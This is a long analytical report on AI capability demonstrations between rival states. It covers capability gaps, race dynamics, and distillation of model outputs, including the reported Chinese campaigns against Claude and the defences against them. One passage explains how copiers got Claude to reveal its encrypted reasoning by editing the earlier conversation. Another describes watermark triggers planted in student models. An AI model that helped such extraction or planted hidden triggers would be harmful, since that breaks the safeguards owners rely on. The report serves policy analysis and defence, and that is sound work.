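Several groups have estimated how long followers take to match the leading models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and the gap grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

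In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on short tasks and a model from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks, though AISI treats the attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

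The true gaps may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

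An owner also needs to know its lead time, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Epoch and AISI instead estimate how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A follower that is four months behind on the Epoch and AISI measure may need eight months to reach the leader's present position if it progresses at half the leader's speed. Forecasts of lead time can also quickly become outdated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those tests may not have measured the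 same capabilities, so the release doesn't prove Amodei wrong.

These figures reflect everything followers did to catch up, including their own research, hiring, replication of published work and training on other models' outputs, so none of them isolates the effect of a demonstration. Many of the leading models were also on sale, which gave followers far more to study than a single demonstration would. The owner needs to know how many months sooner the rival would catch up because of the demonstration, and no one has measured that.

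Some of the lead is safe from disclosure, though. Epoch points out that a laboratory that instantly understood a competitor's new method would still need to train a model, which might take three months. It also doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Because a demonstration can leak ideas but not chips, an owner whose lead rests mostly on having more chips has less to fear from showing what its system can do.

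### Weighing belief against lead time

A simple rule helps to organise these estimates, even when the numbers are guesses. Let the demonstration raise the rival's belief in the capability from *b*<sub>0</sub> to *b*<sub>1</sub>, let *K* be the value of the concession from a fully convinced rival, and let *L* be the number of months of lead lost, each costing *c*. The demonstration is worth giving if

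(*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>) × *K* > *c* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demonstration raises the rival's belief from 0.3 to 0.8, the concession is worth 40, and each month the owner loses is worth 3. The gain is 0.5 times 40, or 20. If the owner loses 4 months by demonstrating, the loss is 12 and the owner comes out 8 ahead. If the owner loses 7 months, the loss is 21 and the owner should stay silent. The break-even point is a little under 7 months.

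A less convincing demonstration can be the better choice. Suppose a smaller version would raise belief only to 0.6 but leak just one month. The owner would gain 12 and lose 3, for a net gain of 9, compared with 8 for the larger demonstration. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 would add 8 to the gain and 9 to the loss. An owner should therefore judge each addition to a demonstration by how much it adds to belief and to leakage, not only whether the whole demonstration yields a net gain.

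The rule assumes that the rival concedes in proportion to its belief, but a government may concede nothing until it is nearly sure. A demonstration that falls just short of that point would reveal information without winning any concession. The rule also gives every month of the lead equal value, although the last months should be worth more, because a rival that has caught up has no reason left to concede. It should count only the months of lead lost because of the demonstration, which may be few if a company is about to sell the same model to the public.

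More seriously, the rule leaves out Fearon's warning that a state expecting to fall behind may attack first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see the same danger if foreign governments come to regard American AI as a threat to their survival. In the invented example, suppose being believed raises the chance of such an attack by 2 percentage points and the owner would lose 500 in an attack. The expected loss of 10 cuts the gain from 20 to 10, so a leak of 4 months is no longer acceptable.

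Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could reassure such governments. They think reassurance would be easier while those governments still doubt that AI could give any country overwhelming power, or that the United States is about to get it. A convincing demonstration could remove both doubts, and the owner may then need to do much more to convince the rival that it won't use that power.

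### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Even if nobody attacks, learning how far along the other side is can change how carefully both sides develop the technology. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful but dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI.

Each state *i* has a research capability *x<sub>i</sub>*, which the model places at random between zero and some maximum. It chooses a level of safety *s<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*. Better performance makes winning more likely but not certain:

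P(*i* wins) = *e*<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*mk<sub>i</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*mk<sub>j</sub>*</sup>).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95 per cent chance when *m* is 6. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity, or how much a state minds the other side winning.

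If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states take more care, and much of the danger comes from weak states that neglect safety and win. If both capabilities are public, behaviour depends on the gap between them. A state that learns it is far behind has little reason to neglect safety, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. Two states that learn they are close both sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap divided by the enmity *η*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 means no risk of disaster, a gap of 0.45 means a 50 per cent risk, and no gap makes disaster certain.

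Which effect is larger depends on *m*. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The threshold is specific to those values and doesn't correspond to anything a government could measure.

Their historical cases illustrate the two effects but hardly test them. When the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Khrushchev, by contrast, boasted about Soviet missiles without offering proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might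 have prevented this race by credibly sharing its capabilities. But that would have revealed how few missiles it had, which Khrushchev was trying to hide.

They expect low decisiveness in new fields, where luck matters more, and high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. By that standard, AI today looks fairly decisive. Developers mostly improve on existing models, and OpenAI found that o1 improved smoothly as it used more computing power. Followers also trail by only months on many tests. In the model, public knowledge appears most dangerous when a race is both close and decisive, though nobody has estimated *m* for AI.

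Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out the owner's decision. In their model, the states' knowledge is set from outside, and revealing a capability doesn't change it. A real demonstration can leak and so shrink the gap it reveals. In the extreme case above, a leak that cut the gap from 0.9 to 0.45 would raise the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. Losing a month of its lead may therefore harm the owner more than its share of the concession helps, especially if the lead was already short.

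## Estimating what a rival can copy from a model's outputs

Before a demonstration, an owner can measure what a rival would gain by distilling the model's outputs better than it can measure anything else the demonstration might leak. Engineers routinely distil models, for example to make a cheaper version of a product, so researchers have tested how much one model can learn from another. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a vast scale, and the two governments disagree about whether this happened and whether it would be wrong.

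### How one model learns from another

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

A copier who can see the probabilities can train the student to match them. The training procedure computes a loss, which measures how far the student's probabilities *S* are from the teacher's probabilities *T*:

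loss = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *T*(*w*) × ln(*T*(*w*) / *S*(*w*)).

The sum over every possible next token *w* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

Suppose the text so far is "the area of a rectangle is its length times its". The teacher assigns a probability of 70 per cent to "width", 20 to "breadth" and 10 to "height", while the student assigns 40, 20 and 40. The loss is about 0.25, and the student can lower it by moving probability from "height" to "width". The student learns from this one sentence how probable the teacher considers each of the three words.

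If the teacher's owner returns only text, the copier sees the word that the teacher picked but not the odds. The student then trains on that text as it would on any other writing. If the teacher wrote *w*\*, the loss is

loss = −ln *S*(*w*\*).

For "width", that is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The sentence doesn't show that "breadth" would also have been acceptable, so the student can learn this only from other sentences in which the teacher uses it. Given enough text, both methods push the student towards the same probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't prevent copying, but it does mean the copier needs more text.

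Commercial services generally hide a model's output probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a rival therefore can't train a model to match them through such a service. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text that another model generated.

A student model picks up its teacher model's faults along with its skills. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies programs that classify sprays of particles produced in physics experiments. The researchers trained each student with and without a teacher. In all 30 pairings, the student trained with a teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the one trained without. A state that copies a rival's model may also copy its weaknesses, and the rival may already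 know what they are.

### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

The answer to a math contest problem may be a single number, such as 204. Training a student model on that answer makes it more likely to write "204" after that problem but helps little with the next one. A reasoning trace breaks the problem into steps, many of which the student can nearly do already and can reuse on other problems. The trace may also run to thousands of tokens, which gives the student much more to learn from.

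*Compress-Distill* (2026) measures the difference by training the same students on full traces and on answers alone. The table gives the percentage of questions each of two students answered correctly.

| Subject | Student A, answers only | Student A, full traces | Student B, answers only | Student B, full traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 13.1 | 45.8 | 31.9 | 94.3 |
| Science | 70.3 | 80.1 | 91.1 | 94.5 |
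| Medicine | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 75.5 |
| Common sense | 67.2 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 84.8 |

Reasoning traces roughly tripled the mathematics scores but added only 3 to 10 points elsewhere. These figures come from a light form of training that adds a small set of weights and leaves the student model's original ones unchanged. When the researchers retrained all of student A's weights on answers alone, it scored 4 per cent in mathematics and under 20 per cent in science. Training on answers without reasoning may therefore damage a student's existing abilities.

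Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, found a similar contrast with a small open model of about 3 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the model scored under 1 per cent before the extra training, 3 per cent after training on questions and answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on reasoning text from leading commercial models. The starting score is so low that the model had probably not learned how to set out a solution, which may account for part of the gain.

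On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same student's score rose from 1 per cent to 11 per cent when it was trained on answers alone, and to between 12 and 16 per cent when it was trained with reasoning. The reasoning added much less here, perhaps because the model was too small to follow it.

Leading companies now withhold raw traces or replace them with summaries, but Allouah and colleagues found that student models also learned from summaries. They note that, besides reasoning text, the useful material includes the sequence in which a model uses its tools and corrects its errors. This matters for demonstrations of hacking or programming, where the model works through a long task. Even if the owner hides all of the model's reasoning, a full log of its commands is a worked solution that another model can learn from, so the owner should count the log as a trace.

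### What students have gained

Early experiments suggested that training on a model's outputs was a weak way to copy its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as the original, but more exacting tests showed that they had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. Increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely improved an imitation model with 13 billion weights.

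Models have since begun to write long reasoning traces. In *s1*, published in January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google model. The Qwen model's score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 27 to 50 per cent.

A rival would probably need to collect more than 1,000 outputs, because Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 from about 59,000 traces, selecting for difficulty, variety and good writing. Training on a random 1,000 raised the score only to 37 per cent. The student model's original training had also included a great deal of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it to apply at greater length what it had already learned. They would have helped a model without that training much less.

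DeepSeek's own students show how much depends on the model that does the learning. The company distilled R1 into several Qwen models of different sizes. Epoch AI puts the training text at around 4 billion tokens and gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
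| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student came within 10 points of its teacher on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH, but on GPQA, the hard science questions, it scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The teacher's maker trained these students and could use as many raw traces as it liked. That is the best possible access, and a foreign copier would rarely have it.

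Epoch AI estimates that, without a teacher, the students would have needed at least hundreds of times more computing in their original training to reach the same MATH scores, but only several times more to reach the same GPQA scores. Across a wider range of tests, it guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing by a factor of several.

Experiments also find that the gains are uneven. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student with 4 billion weights learned from the text of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat, without seeing its probabilities. It gained between 21 and 41 points on mathematics contests but less than 2 points on each of three other tests. Judging by the contests alone would greatly overstate how far the student had caught up. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that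 a student can match its teacher's score on a test while losing abilities that the test doesn't measure.

Training a better student model does not always require a stronger teacher, and a smaller teacher often works better. According to *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026), a student can't absorb reasoning that is far too hard for it and learns little from reasoning that is too easy. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to the strongest available teachers.

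A rival state whose laboratories are a few months behind can learn well from a stronger model's outputs because its own models can follow most of the steps, though much of the material will be familiar. But Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory moves into a field where its models are still weak, and gives the example of a research-level physics test on which American models are far ahead. This is a problem for the stronger model's owner, because a demonstration usually covers such a field. The owner gains little by showing a rival something the rival's models can already do.

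### The campaigns against American models

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. Its first published count of copying by Chinese laboratories, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

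The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, maker of the GLM models | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
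| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. This doesn't show that copying grew twelvefold, because the two totals cover different laboratories and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the traffic. Also, not every exchange provided new material to learn from. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as its own, keeping at least some for training.

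All the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted models on general sale. It saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. An owner who keeps a model private and reveals it only in a demonstration is much better placed to prevent copying than a company with millions of customers.

The US government made similar accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with Beijing's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of how they developed AI.

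Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). They show that training on the outputs of American models has spread from universities into industry. In a paper from November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers in Shanghai described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and using these to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

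Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, chiefly to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not tell companies to copy American models.

### What the campaigns were worth to the copiers

Anthropic and the American officials making these accusations both have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it cited the campaigns as a reason for such controls, since distilling on this scale also requires advanced chips. The officials are in a wider dispute with Beijing over technology. These interests do not make the counts false, and Anthropic can observe its own traffic better than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check how it traced the accounts to particular laboratories.

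China's commerce ministry rejected the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also calling the practice widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary and translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, The Straits Times reported. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

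The sharpest dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of building it with the help of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on general sale. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports the exchange and researchers' complaints that the officials had given no evidence.

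Xian's dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed much. Lambert, who has no stake in Moonshot's defence, also thinks Fable came too late to matter. The dates don't rule out a contribution, because a laboratory could add a final round of training on new examples within 15 days. They also don't rebut the charge that Moonshot used older Claude models, which are the main subject of Anthropic's September report.

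According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. K3 therefore probably trained on text that Claude wrote. But a model can learn the name from such text without learning much else, so the finding is evidence of copying but doesn't show how much the copying helped.

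The advisory from the three agencies says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling a list of other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out too late to have helped train the original versions. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after V3, while Claude 3.7 came out that February and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Other models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did exist in time. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for what went into R1, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek is innocent.

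Even an exact count of exchanges would not show how much a copier gained. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated from the February counts that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 4 billion used to train the R1 students. He thought this amount of text could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. He also warned that text from a stronger teacher sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict.

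He doubts that distillation explains China's progress mainly because of how laboratories now train their best models. They train a model first on a vast body of general text, then on worked examples, where a teacher's outputs are most useful, and finally by reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in that last stage goes into producing the model's own attempts at problems, which a teacher's outputs can't replace. He argues that as laboratories have expanded reinforcement learning, distillation has contributed a smaller share of a model's performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes much the same view, granting that distillation gives reasoning a useful start but denying that it drives Chinese progress.

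American officials disagree with this, though not always in the same way. One told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor. According to a White House memorandum from April 2026, models built this way perform comparably on select benchmarks but fall short of the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. The memorandum suggests that distillation had limits, but it doesn't contradict the September advisory, because a company could make distillation the core of its strategy and still fall short.

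Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a student model's reasoning, programming and use of tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges contain little about either. If so, an owner who demonstrates a model's mathematics could also be improving the rival's ability to hack. Anthropic's report gives no scores or sizes for these experiments, so readers cannot tell how large the effect was.

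The evidence that Chinese laboratories have trained on the outputs of American models is strong, because Reuters found signs of it in the laboratories' own papers and Anthropic saw the traffic. The evidence that they owe most of their progress to this training is much weaker. To test that claim, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American text and compare the results. The laboratories may have done this privately, but no one has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

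### From a public service to a supervised demonstration

These campaigns are a poor guide to what a single demonstration would leak. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) suggests describing a copier by its query budget, the total number of requests it can make, and its data budget, the number of different questions it can ask. A determined copier can make both very large on a public service, but the owner sets both in a supervised demonstration.

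Suppose a rival watches a model solve 300 problems. Alibaba's campaign, at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, would have completed 300 exchanges in about nine seconds. The rival gets 150,000 tokens if the owner shows only final solutions of 500 tokens each, or 6 million if the owner shows traces of 20,000 tokens each. Even 6 million tokens is less than a six-hundredth of the text used to train the student models distilled from R1.

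The number of tokens can still understate what a rival could copy, as *s1* showed with its 1,000 examples. Three hundred full traces would be almost a third as many, and an owner who wants to impress will choose hard and varied problems, which also teach best. Three hundred final answers alone are much less useful for distillation. The rival could use them to grade its own model's attempts in reinforcement learning, but laboratories look for tens of thousands of tasks for that. So for an owner worried about distillation, whether to show traces usually matters more than whether to show 200 problems or 400.

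This reasoning doesn't apply when a single output is valuable in itself. If the model finds a flaw in widely used software, the rival can exploit it without training anything.

An owner can estimate what a rival could copy from a demonstration by trying the copying itself beforehand. It would take the strongest open-weight model from the rival's country and train it on exactly the outputs that the demonstration would reveal. For comparison, it would train a second copy of the original model on a similar amount of text from models that anyone can already use. It would then test both on new problems of the same kind as those in the demonstration. The difference between the two scores estimates what the demonstration adds to what the rival could get elsewhere.

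The owner can convert that difference into months by dividing it by the monthly rate at which the rival's models have been improving on the same test. In a hypothetical example, the student scores 44 per cent after training on public text and 46 per cent after training on the demonstration. If the rival's models have been gaining 2 points a month, the outputs would shorten the owner's lead by about one month. At the earlier value of 3 per month, the loss is 3, which the owner can compare with the value of the concession it hopes to win.

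The estimate is probably too low, because the rival may have a stronger unreleased model and engineers who are better at distillation than the owner's. When Allouah and colleagues tested outputs that a teacher model had altered to hinder copying, student models that made better use of the same text scored roughly 50 per cent higher than those trained in the simplest way. The owner should therefore have its best engineers run the trial. They should also test the student on dangerous tasks that the demonstration doesn't include, since Anthropic's findings suggest that improved reasoning can carry over to such tasks.

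## Limiting what can be copied without spoiling the proof

Companies that sell access to their models can make distillation harder by restricting who uses a model, how much each user asks and which parts of the output users see, or by altering the output so that other models learn less from it. An owner planning a demonstration can use some of these measures. But the owner has to convince a suspicious government rather than keep customers satisfied, and some kinds of protection give that government good reason to doubt what it sees.

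### Restricting who can ask, and how much

A company can try to deny copiers any service. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* recommends stricter identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers often use these to gain access. Copiers replace the accounts they lose, so Anthropic also looks for signs that many accounts belong to one campaign, such as similar wording or shared payment methods. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

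Companies can also limit how many questions an account can ask. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic progressively lowers the quotas of accounts it suspects. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated probing expensive.

Nobody has published figures for how much these two measures reduce what a copier learns. Quotas alone probably do little against a large network of accounts. If Anthropic had limited each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it found in February to one question a day, the accounts could still have collected 24,000 answers a day. The *s1* experiment needed only 1,000 well-chosen answers.

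Anthropic says its filters block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that some customers may be charged for those blocked requests.

### Hiding the reasoning

A student model usually learns more from reasoning traces than from answers, so companies try hardest to protect the traces. OpenAI has hidden its models' traces since o1. Google at first showed Gemini's and then stopped, probably because it feared distillation, as Lambert wrote in Interconnects. Even so, Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, and OpenAI says it disrupted a similar effort against its own models, according to VOA.

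A trace is hard to hide because the model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Anthropic sends the reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message. Copiers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy: the service now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning haven't changed since Claude produced it. If they have, it returns an error or, if the customer prefers, continues without the old reasoning. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, so a copier who is banned can't open a new account and reuse the reasoning already collected. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation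 attacks against Claude* describes a separate two-stage filter that looks for requests that try to extract the reasoning.

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. For honest customers, the safeguards are mainly an inconvenience. Customers may need to rewrite programs that shorten long conversations or change tools partway through, and they may pay for many more tokens when a model loses its earlier reasoning.

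Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and no outsider has audited it. The figure covers only Anthropic's service, so copiers may have moved to other companies' models. Anthropic also admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. A copier that gets a hundredth of the text may still learn much more than a hundredth as much. A campaign that would have collected 400 billion tokens would still get 4 billion, about as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

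### Whether the defences slow the copiers

A better test is whether the copiers' next models arrive later or turn out weaker. The one reported delay is at Zhipu (also called Z.AI), which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was behind schedule (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Two unnamed people confirmed the delay, but only one said safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

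New American limits on Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad make the delay harder to interpret. The same person said the limits could push the release into 2027. They took effect only on 19 November, so they probably don't explain why the model was already late, although Zhipu may have changed its plans in anticipation. The model's size could also explain much of the delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model Zhipu had been building on, and large training projects often run late for ordinary reasons.

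Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly slow the later training that produces updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power slow the initial training of the flagships. If he is right, a late flagship is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Zhipu also released an intermediate model, GLM-5.4, three days before the Reuters report, which is the kind of release the safeguards should have delayed.

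### Altering the output so that it teaches badly

Researchers have also tried leaving the reasoning visible but making it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the odds with which the teacher picks each word. Where the teacher would give word *w* the probability *T*(*w*), it instead picks *w* with a probability proportional to

*T*(*w*) × *e*<sup>*λD*(*w*)</sup>.

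*D*(*w*) estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning to write *w* at that point, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. The owner doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it estimates the harm on a stand-in:

1. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and adjusts the weights very slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, say, mathematics.
2. At each step, it compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next word.
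3. If the worsened copy finds a word more likely than the original does, *D* is positive, because learning to write that word would push a student towards the worsened copy.

In the earlier example, the teacher gave "width" a probability of 70 per cent, "breadth" 20 and "height" 10. If *λD* is 1 for "height" and 0 for the others, the probabilities become about 60, 17 and 23 per cent. Each change is small, but a long trace contains thousands of them.

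In the experiments, the teacher still answered 70 per cent of the problems correctly, while a student trained on its traces did worse than it had before training. Making the teacher's word choice more random could harm the student as much, but only when it also cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent.

Honest users also have to read the trace, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much a defence harms them. At roughly the 70 per cent setting, one trace about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" repeated several times and an apology for being unable to help with painting charges, before reaching the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of these defences should also measure whether the traces are fluent and usable. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each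 trace and takes into account how easily a copier could detect the changes.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) produced more readable text by having a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning. They tested many instructions for the second model on small students and kept those that harmed the students most. The most harmful instruction cut students' accuracy by up to 61 per cent, to below 20 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH, and paraphrasing the rewritten reasoning before training made the students even worse. The teacher's measured accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH.

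These results may not hold against a capable state. Ma and colleagues used student models with 1 to 3 billion weights and mainly tested ordinary training on the text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail when the copier then trains its student by reinforcement learning, as any serious laboratory would.

Keeping a reasoning trace informative also seems to limit how well it can be protected against copying. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting traces without losing their content, but Ma and colleagues judge that the method does little to stop a student model from learning. This is unsurprising, since a model can often learn from a trace that still explains the solution to a person.

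Ma and colleagues can also hide a watermark in a tenth of the traces, so that a student model trained on them responds to a secret trigger. With 20 test questions, they detected at least 99 per cent of the students trained on the traces and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of the others. But a watermark can't prevent copying, and the owner could check for one only in models it can query, which rules out a rival's secret military system.

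### Why a rival should distrust altered outputs

If a government watching a demonstration knows that the owner may have degraded the outputs to limit copying, it can't tell whether a mediocre result comes from a strong system with heavy protection or a weak system with none. The owner can say that its system is much better than it looks, but a state with a weak system would say the same.

If protection lowers accuracy, the owner has to show the rival more outputs, even when the rival knows exactly how much accuracy is lost. Suppose a state with the capability solves 90 per cent of a set of hard problems, and a state without it solves 50 per cent. A rival that starts at even odds would typically reach odds of 20 to 1 that the owner has the capability after about 8 problems. If protection lowers the owner's success rate to 70 per cent, the rival needs about 36. The owner then has to reveal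 more than four times as many outputs, and the rival can try to learn from each one.

Rewriting can also make a system look more capable than it is. The teacher that Ma and colleagues used has 7 billion weights, but the model that rewrote its traces has about 120 billion. The teacher's scores rose because the larger model corrected some of its mistakes. A bluffing state could have experts correct a weak system's answers and claim that the rewriting was meant to prevent copying.

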